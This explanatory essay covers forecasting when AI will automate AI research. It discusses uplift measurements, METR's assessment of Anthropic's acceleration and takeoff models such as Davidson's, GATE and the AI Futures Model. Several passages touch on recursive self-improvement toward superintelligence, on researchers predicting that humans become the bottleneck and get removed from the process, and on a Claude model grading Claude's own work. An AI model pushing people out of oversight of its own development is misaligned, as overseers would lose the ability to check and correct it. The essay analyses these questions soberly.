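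We also can't separate λ from φ using data from a period of steady growth. Returns of 1 could mean that λ is 1 and φ is 0, or that both are 0.5. If the number of researchers doubles every year, efficiency also doubles every year in either case. But if that number then stops growing, a further hundredfold gain in efficiency takes 143 years in the first case and 26 in the second.

The choice of metric adds another difficulty. A Transformer whose design never changes could appear to improve rapidly or not at all, depending on the comparison. Benchmarks can also mislead, since developers may improve the abilities that benchmarks measure more than other abilities. Reaching a milestone also requires ability rather than efficiency. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring output by intelligence would lower the estimated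 returns to effort.

Experiments could distinguish between some of these explanations. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. This would be expensive, and only a few companies could do it at the largest scales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling both doubles effort whatever σ is, so the last answer would give λ directly. If managers expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast, λ would be log2(1.5), or about 0.58. The other two answers would help show how well researchers and compute can replace each other.

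## Adjusting for research done by AI

AI companies increasingly use AI for their own research, so headcount and computing power no longer measure all the effort that goes into the next model. A forecaster who wants to include AI's contribution has to distinguish three quantities: the share of research tasks AI does, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work (uplift), and how fast AI capability improves relative to a past period (the pace of progress). These can differ a lot. For example, AI could do half of a company's research tasks and provide an uplift of 2x, while the pace of progress is only 20% above that of the past period.

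### Why a large coding uplift can mean a small gain in pace

If a company's researchers spend 40% of their time coding and an AI makes coding five times as fast, work that used to take 100 hours now takes 68, with 60 hours for other work and 40 / 5 = 8 hours for coding. The fivefold coding uplift is therefore a labor uplift of 100 / 68, or about 1.5x.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI coding doesn't provide any. If labor and compute have equal weight and σ is 1, as in one row of the previous section's table, research effort rises with the square root of labor, so it goes up by a factor of 1.21. Better algorithms supply roughly half of AI progress, and larger training runs supply the rest. Only the first half speeds up, which gives

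pace of progress = ½ + ½ × √(labor uplift)

or 1.11x. Even instant coding would raise the pace only to 1.15x, because the other 60 hours of work would remain.

| Labor uplift | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.6x | 1.13x |
| 4x | 1.5x |
| 9x | 2x |
| 12x | 2.2x |

Other estimates are similar. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that a 1.6x labor uplift makes overall progress about 1.2x as fast, and reports Anthropic's estimate that a 4x uplift would make it less than twice as fast.

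### Trials and surveys of productivity

The obvious way to measure uplift is to have people do some tasks with AI and some without. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down by 20%. It started a larger trial with newer tools that August, which produced the range of 1.04x to 1.2x mentioned earlier. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable.

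The main problem was that some developers stayed out of the trial because they refused to work without AI. If half of all developers get a 3x uplift and half get 1.1x, and everyone in the first group stays out, the trial will measure an uplift of only 1.1x. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. These problems get worse as AI gets better, so this kind of trial is least reliable when uplift is large.

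Surveys avoid the refusals but rely on people's impressions. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated a median uplift of 2x and a mean of 2.5x from Claude Opus 4.6, and for the later Claude Mythos Preview the geometric mean was 4x, according to Todd. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if the 4x figure were right, Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if each employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay describes this as very unlikely. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt estimated the true figure at about 1.6x.

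METR (2026) also criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It cited its own earlier research on how badly calibrated people are on such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR still thinks the uplift to individual researchers is plausibly above 2x.

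Whether that is right depends on what people do with the extra code. If coding becomes eight times as fast at the company above and researchers keep the same mix of work, their uplift is 1.5x. If they can shift to projects that use much more code, and code and other work substitute for each other as labor and compute do when σ is 1, the uplift is 8^0.4, or 2.3x. But much of the extra code may be for things nobody would have bothered with before, such as a nicer chart, which are worth less than the work they accompany.

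### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure directly the share of research tasks done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how much AI research AI performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree whose finest level has 378 types of task. Claude then investigated how people carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

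Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

These shares are consistent with a wide range of uplifts. If the tasks AI led took no human time and AI saved no time elsewhere, the uplift would be 1 / 0.74, or 1.35x. If AI also made the 64% of tasks it collaborated on three times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2x. The grading could also be biased because Claude was grading Claude, though a constant bias wouldn't explain why the share of tasks AI led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

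### Choosing experiments

If AI only speeds up coding, compute for experiments will limit how much it can help. AI that chooses better experiments could get around this limit by learning more from the same compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill, which they call experimental research taste, on eight open-ended AI research problems.

They separated taste from coding ability by splitting each job in two. A "Researcher", either a person or the AI being tested, describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results, and the Researcher decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. The human Researchers were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, with at least two per problem. The experts were paid to read up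 on the subject first and could not use AI to design experiments. The best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

An AI's score is the ratio of the compute the expert needed to the compute the AI needed to get the same result. An AI that needs 20 hours of compute to match what the expert achieved with 40 scores 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best AI's score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

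In the same data, the best AI's performance, measured by the quality of its final answer regardless of compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months and has not accelerated. So AI has become much faster at matching experts' results, but its ability to surpass them has improved at the same rate as before. The problems also have quick feedback and answers that are easy to check, and the Researcher doesn't choose which problem to work on.

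AI seems to be weaker at that choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing. The answers are researchers' opinions, not the results of carrying out the proposals, so the models could conceivably be right where they disagree, but I would not base a forecast on that.

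### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Uplift, taste and shares of tasks are indirect evidence about the pace of progress. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it in detail.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

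The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 times before METR added unreleased models.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x, and it offers two explanations for why this is lower than the 1.9x for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9x probably overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to put more trust in the comparison within Anthropic. Overall, METR judged that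 Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

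Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The cuts cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The 1.9x is the part of the case that METR could publish, so the public can't see the grounds for the 80% judgment.

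There are other reasons for some caution. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

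In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

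### How much of the speed-up AI causes

A pace of 1.9x is 0.9 above the old pace. If AI causes 80% of that increase, it adds 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would give a pace of about 1.7x. Lifland and colleagues use this figure as the AI-caused pace implied by METR's report. The table shows the same calculation for METR's other results, along with the labor uplift that would be needed, calculated with the formula from the start of this section.

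| METR's result | Pace of progress | Pace due to AI | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1x | 1.08x | 1.3x |
| All developers included | 1.4x | 1.32x | 2.7x |
| Main estimate | 1.9x | 1.72x | 6x |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9x | 2.52x | 16x |

The choice between 1.4x and 1.9x matters because an uplift of 2.7x is close to what skeptics of the staff surveys already believed, while 6x would have surprised almost everyone outside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would raise the pace of progress to 1.7x by November.

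Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the uplift must be higher still. Doubling overall progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain, and squares it to get a labor uplift of 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5 in the previous section's equation, improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast requires an uplift of about 6x at first, and 12.5x by the time the algorithms are twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been.

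Cotra estimates roughly 10x, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since Greenblatt thought the 4x that staff reported in spring was really 1.6x. If staff still overstate the figure by the same factor, 12x is really 4.8x. The formula then gives a pace of 1.6x, which is still close to METR's main estimate.

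### Using the pace in a forecast

A milestone that was four years away at the old pace is about 28 months away at a steady 1.7 times that pace. If the pace starts at 1.7 times the old one and doubles every year, the wait is about 17 months. So the forecast depends about as much on how the pace will change as on the current pace.

A forecast that extends the trend in benchmark scores since October 2025 already includes AI's help, which made those scores rise faster. Dividing the remaining time by 1.7 would count that help twice and put this milestone about a year too early. The adjustment is appropriate for forecasts that start from an older trend or from human effort alone.

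For the same reason, it matters how much of the 1.9x is due to AI. That part should grow as AI gets better at research, whereas any part due to a one-time improvement in training data may disappear.

### When the feedback speeds up and when it fades

Suppose AI multiplied researchers' labor by ten and then got no better at research. Effort would be 3.2 times as high as before. With returns to research of 1, algorithms would eventually become 3.2 times as efficient as they would have been without the uplift, and then improve at the old rate. Algorithms would keep improving faster than that only if the uplift kept rising. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year, so the tenfold uplift would bring a milestone forward by only about five months.

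It can keep rising because better AI does better research. In the simplest version, AI has taken over all the research labor and the stock of chips is fixed. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the company run twice as many AI researchers. That raises effort by less than a factor of two, because the compute for experiments hasn't changed. Progress then keeps accelerating if

labor's weight in research × returns to research > 1

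With equal weights for labor and compute, the returns have to be above 2. With the weights from OpenAI's budget, where labor counts for a third, they have to be above 3. Most of the previous section's estimates of the returns are lower than that.

Small differences in the product around 1 have large effects. If the first doubling of efficiency takes four months, φ is 0 and the product is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. In theory, infinitely many doublings then fit into 31 months, though in practice algorithms would reach some limit first. If the product is instead 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last and the tenth takes 14 months, so progress would still be rapid but would be slowing down.

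The condition leaves out two effects that favor acceleration. More efficient algorithms make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, and if smarter researchers choose better experiments, they learn more from the fixed stock of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time for research taste into the AI Futures Project's model, the estimated chance that improvements in taste alone would sustain ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the recent trend continues and that taste measured in small experiments on one chip reflects taste at a frontier company.

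The other omission is that AI takes over research gradually. If AI does half the tasks instantly, the uplift is 2x. At 75% it is 4x, at 90% it is 10x and at 99% it is 100x. A steady rise in the share of tasks therefore produces an accelerating rise in uplift, whatever the returns are. This acceleration ends once AI does everything, and the condition above then applies. It also depends on AI getting through the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest.

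### The bottleneck argument

People who doubt that AI will speed up research greatly usually argue that research needs things AI labor can't supply. Someone has to run the experiments, large training runs take weeks however clever their designers are, and people have to check what the AI has done. If σ is well below 1, even unlimited labor multiplies effort only a few times. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, partly because it expected smaller speed-ups than before.

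A company short of compute can use it more efficiently. If AI gets 2.3 times as much out of each chip-hour, as Opus 5.5 did compared with the experts in *TasteVal*, ten times the labor raises effort by a factor of 4.8 instead of 3.2 when σ is 1. That estimate is probably too high, because a company's best researchers may already waste less compute than an outside expert working on an unfamiliar problem. Using compute more efficiently also wouldn't shorten a single long training run.

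METR's evidence favors the reply for now. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the details of that analysis, so readers can't tell how hard METR looked or how close the nearest bottleneck might be. The finding also covers only a year. A compute shortage that limits effort to a few times its old level would be hard to notice at an uplift of 2x or 3x but would matter a great deal at 30x.

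### What AI researchers expect

Before this evidence existed, opinion was badly divided. METR (2025) described economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months, and skeptics who expected a much smaller effect. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) found a similar split in interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere.

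Seventeen of the 25 researchers described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up people's coding, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle. One academic predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" at that final stage and that companies would try to remove people from the process. The researchers agreed that AI could improve itself repeatedly, but they disagreed about when this would happen and how fast. Those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

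These numbers are weak evidence. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably unusually interested in the subject. Some were recruited through personal connections or other participants' recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured. The split between companies and universities could mean that people at the companies knew something those at universities didn't, or that people who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies pursuing it.

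The interviews are more useful for predicting what outsiders will be able to see. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. They mentioned that companies want to keep an advantage over rivals, and that chips serving customers can't also do research. If companies do keep such AI internal, a speed-up will show up late in forecasts based on released models. If progress is twice as fast as before, a company that holds a model back for six months is hiding progress that used to take a year.

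## Combining difficulty and effort into a date

Forecasting a date means combining uncertain estimates of how much work the milestone needs, how fast effort is growing, how much progress that effort produces, and how much AI adds to it. Putting the middle of each estimate's range into a formula gives one date, but not the probability of a much earlier or later one.

Forecasters usually combine uncertain estimates of difficulty and effort using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input, with likelier values coming up more often, and simulates progress from those values until the milestone is reached. It repeats this thousands of times with new values. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs reach the milestone before 2029, the forecast is a 30% chance of reaching it before then. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached it.

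### A simulation with six runs

Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone needs 30, 1,000 or 100,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Effective compute might keep growing tenfold a year, or slow to threefold after two years as money and chips run short. The first section's formula, ln(D / E) / ln(g), gives a date for each combination, counting from the end of 2026. The percentages are the probabilities the forecaster assigns to each row and column.

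| Effective compute needed | Tenfold growth throughout (40%) | Growth slows after two years (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times today's (25%) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 |
| 1,000 times (50%) | End of 2029 | Early 2031 |
| 100,000 times (25%) | End of 2031 | Spring 2035 |

The slower column uses the formula twice. For the middle row, the first two years supply a factor of 100, and the remaining factor of ten takes ln(10) / ln(3), or 2.1 years.

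If the rows and columns are independent, the probability of each cell is its row's probability times its column's, so "end of 2029" has a probability of 50% × 40% = 20%. Adding up the cells in date order gives 25% by mid-2028, 45% by the end of 2029, 75% by early 2031 and 85% by the end of 2031. The median is early 2031.

A real simulation does this with thousands of combinations and lets growth take any value, which usually produces a long tail of late dates. A thousandfold increase takes three years at tenfold growth per year, about two at thirtyfold, and more than six at threefold. This asymmetry is one reason Lifland's 10% date for an Automated Coder (AC) in August was less than three years before the median, while the 90% date was four decades after it.

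The inputs are also often linked. If a milestone is easier than expected, AI will probably start helping with research sooner, so effort will grow faster. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt says that deciding AI was further along also led him to expect faster progress that year. Suppose the easiest row in the table always goes with fast growth and the hardest with slow growth, while the overall chance of each row and column stays the same. The chance of still waiting after 2031 then rises from 15% to 25%, so a forecaster who samples linked inputs separately will be too confident.

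Running the simulation more times doesn't fix any of this. With 10,000 runs, random sampling typically moves a 50% estimate by about half a percentage point, far less than choosing different ranges does.

### Davidson's takeoff model

The formula assumes that the growth rate doesn't depend on how good AI already is. Once AI does some of the research, this no longer holds, and a model has to recalculate the effort at each small step forward in time. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), published by Open Philanthropy, presents an influential model of this kind. The model estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them.

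The main inputs to Davidson's model are the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task, with a median estimate of 10^36 FLOP using 2022 algorithms, and the gap between that amount and the compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000.

The model divides AI research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Total research effort combines AI labor, human labor and compute for experiments. An equation like Jones's determines how much this effort improves software. Better software and larger training runs raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats. The model produces a full path over time, so a user can read off the date of any level of automation.

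The median time to get from 20% to 100% was three years. In the decade before the report, effective compute in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years. The time is shorter in the model because investment rises and AI does more of the research.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that allowing for AI's own contribution moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 for Davidson's settings, and says that more recent data on compute and algorithms would put the median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

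A rough calculation gives much the same answer. The largest training run now uses about 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year since the end of 2022, that run is equivalent to one using 10^31 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which leaves a gap of five factors of ten. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, closing the gap would take three years, until the end of 2029. If algorithms have improved only threefold a year, the gap is about seven factors of ten and the date is 2033.

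The compute requirement has a large effect on the date because each extra factor of ten takes time to reach. The date also depends on the gap between the compute AI needs to do 20% of tasks and the compute it needs to do all of them. If doing all of them takes 10^36 FLOP, a wider gap means that AI can do 20% with less compute, so it starts speeding up research earlier but takes longer to get from 20% to 100%. There isn't much evidence about how wide the gap is: the huge variety of tasks in the economy suggests a wide one, but nobody has measured it.

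### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* also combines a compute requirement with gradual automation, but puts them inside a model of the whole economy that calculates investment. As AI automates more work, output rises, which provides more money for chips and makes buying them more worthwhile. Adjustment costs limit how fast investment can respond by making a sudden expansion more expensive than a gradual one.

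GATE's outputs include investment and economic growth as well as the date of full automation. With its median inputs, GATE reaches AGI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The compute requirement sets the threshold the simulation has to reach, and the rules for investment and research largely determine how fast it gets there. An online version lets users change the inputs and try out policies.

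Both models keep running after AI has taken over all AI research, but their creators don't claim that they describe that period well.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 sets the requirement from recent AI performance instead of from the brain. It has three stages.

The first ends with the AC. The forecaster extends the trend in METR's time horizon to the length that an AC would supposedly need, and the model converts that into effective compute. It then projects effective compute forward, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, which can slow the trend, and for coding done by AI, which can speed it up.

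The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which must also match the best human's research taste. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, and how fast that taste improves as effective compute grows.

In the third stage, AI does all the research. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs in December, taste didn't improve fast enough, and if nothing else were improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the last. But doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Some runs went from a SAR to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration stopped and further progress required more chips.

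In the first stage, the shape of the time-horizon trend matters most. Kokotajlo's settings gave an AC in 2029 if each doubling of the horizon took less effective compute than the one before, and in 2034 if every doubling took the same amount. Cutting the current doubling time to four months moved the 2034 date up to 2030.

Other inputs also affect the forecast date. With median inputs and accelerating time horizons, the group's older AI 2027 model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model forecast one in December 2031.

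| Change from the older model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | About 2 years later |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year later |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labor | About 1 year later |
| New estimates, mainly of the time-horizon trend | About 1 year later |

Only the last row comes mostly from watching AI systems improve. The group also says that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

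In the new model, runs that reach the superhuman coder early are more likely to accelerate quickly afterward. In 17% of all runs, each doubling in the third stage sped up at least as much as in the AI 2027 model. Among runs that reached the superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35%.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a smaller version by Thomas Kwa, with deliberately conservative assumptions. The model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Even so, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of its simulations.

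### One forecast through 2026

The group reran its model several times in 2026, and the dates moved earlier each time.

| Update | Main change | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Faster time-horizon trend | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Uplift and revenue added | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 |
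| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project explained that in April, Lifland joined Kokotajlo in assuming a faster time-horizon trend, with a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 5.5. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) also moved about a year and a half earlier.

The August update changed how the model estimates the ability an AC needs. The coding part of the model has three unknowns: how much AI speeds up coding now, whether there is a long tail of very hard coding tasks, and the level of ability at which AI can do all of them. Before the update, the model set the third using the time-horizon trend. Lifland and colleagues added a version that infers it from how fast uplift is growing and another that infers it from revenue. Each forecaster assigned weights to the three versions, with the uplift version getting the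 most, and the model combined the results.

Two smaller changes in August made the model's forecasts more conservative. Earlier versions had assumed that better algorithms improved AI at once, but a company has to train a new model to benefit from them. The group added this delay, which made very fast acceleration less likely. It also stopped treating today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI, because doing so had counted some of AI's help twice.

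The November update was much larger. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, had given a SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, all three expected one in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic and the 1.7x speed-up from AI that it implied.

To use that figure in the full model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulation runs in which the speed-up in November 2026 matched it. Forecasters often update a simulation this way to fit what has happened. The median date for a SAR in the remaining runs was February 2027. In a typical run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

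Fewer than 4% of the runs with Kokotajlo's August settings reached 1.7x by November, so the filter keeps only unusual combinations of inputs. Filtering this way is fine if the model has the right structure and the original inputs were off. If the structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match the November figure for the wrong reasons, and their dates are not much use as forecasts. Lifland and colleagues suspect that the inputs, the structure, or both were wrong, but couldn't determine which.

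The dates were later when runs also had to match a second condition, that AI was already making progress 1.2 times as fast in May. The excess over 1x would then have risen from 0.2 to 0.7 in the six months to November, doubling about every 3.3 months. That is very fast, but slower than in most of the runs that matched only the November figure.

### Agreement between methods

The November update also used several simpler methods, most of them extending a single trend.

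| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, runs matching a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Sometime in 2027 |

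The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Of the two dates for the capabilities index, only the later one relies on staff reports. Davidson's model gives a date only on the assumption that AI software can keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips.

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because they rely heavily on data from the same company and the same few months. If Anthropic's scores overstate its progress, or if something other than AI caused more of the acceleration, several of the dates move later together.

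Suppose six methods each give a date with a typical error of 12 months. If the errors were independent, the average of the six dates would have a typical error of about five months. If half the variance of each error came from a source that all the methods share, the average would have a typical error of about nine months. Using a thousand such methods would only reduce that to about eight and a half months.

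*前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, points out that there is also less public evidence for the 1.7x figure than for the trend in Anthropic's scores.

Lifland and colleagues called the agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods in August only "a somewhat encouraging sign". Agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods used data from different companies, or if different people chose their inputs without seeing one another's results.

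### Adjustments outside the model

Forecasters rarely publish exactly what their model produces. They think the model leaves something out, so they use their judgment to adjust the result and call the outcome their "all-things-considered" forecast.

In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's AC median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90% date from 2062 to 2085. (The April update gives the starting median as early 2032.) The main reason was that the model might contain unknown mistakes. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model, moving its December 2028 date to 2030, and was glad of it after the group found problems with that model. The other reason was that the model assumes training data improves in step with algorithms, but companies might run short of good data, especially where AI-generated text is a poor substitute.

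Kokotajlo added a year in December but moved the August result only one month earlier, to allow for how closely events were following the AI 2027 scenario. Halstead thought the August model's probabilities of the AC arriving soon were too high, and reduced them from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

A forecaster can make this kind of adjustment explicit by giving some weight to the possibility that the model is badly wrong. Halstead's figures roughly match a forecast that puts 80% of the weight on the model and 20% on a slower alternative, in which the AC has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. For 2030, that gives 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. Critics can then dispute the specific weights and probabilities.

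Unknown mistakes can also make a forecast too late. The model doesn't include AI improving chips or helping to produce them, so Lifland sped up the period after the AC, which raised the chance of superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. Halstead made a similar change but also gave a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck would make the step from AC to TED-AI take at least six months.

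Without such adjustments, a simple model can produce forecasts that are more confident than the evidence justifies, because it only accounts for the causes of delay that someone included. A reader of the same METR note on LessWrong found its forecast that AI would automate 99% of AI research before 2040 implausibly confident.

### If nobody slows down

Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Before that, its forecasters hadn't agreed on whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns. Their supporting material implied that they did, but some of them explicitly assumed there would be none. The change in assumption could therefore explain a small part of how the dates moved between earlier and later updates.

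Readers who add the chance of a slowdown back in can't treat it as independent of the forecast, because governments and companies are more likely to act if progress is fast. Suppose a SAR has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody intervenes, and people would stop it in 30% of the cases where it was about to arrive but impose a slowdown in only 5% of the others. The chance of a SAR by then is 35%. Using the average chance of a slowdown, 17.5%, would incorrectly give 41%.

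The November authors call for a pause, so they hope the condition on their forecast fails. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likewise notes that a pause or agreed limits would lengthen timelines. How likely that is depends on politics, and Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who have forecast AI's abilities well have a much worse record at forecasting politics. Keeping the condition separate at least lets readers apply their own view of politics without redoing the technical forecast.

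### The case for later dates

Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and said it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. One reason is that small changes in acceleration can move the date a lot. If progress is now 1.7 times as fast as before and stays at that pace, a milestone that was ten years away at the old pace would take nearly six years. It would take 38 months if the pace doubles every two years, and 28 months if it doubles every year.

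*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues against the November forecast in more detail. The first objection is that the step from a SAR to TED-AI might not be easy. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to learn medicine, law or management, where it can't quickly check whether it did well. METR's report is about AI research, so it gives no reason to think this step will be easy.

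That step makes a big difference to the forecast. Suppose a SAR has a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the same date if it follows in time in two-thirds of those cases, but only a 15% chance if it does so in a fifth of them.

Tadepalli's second objection is that experiment compute may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, so productivity and experiment compute probably rose together. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli estimates that twice the usual amount of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

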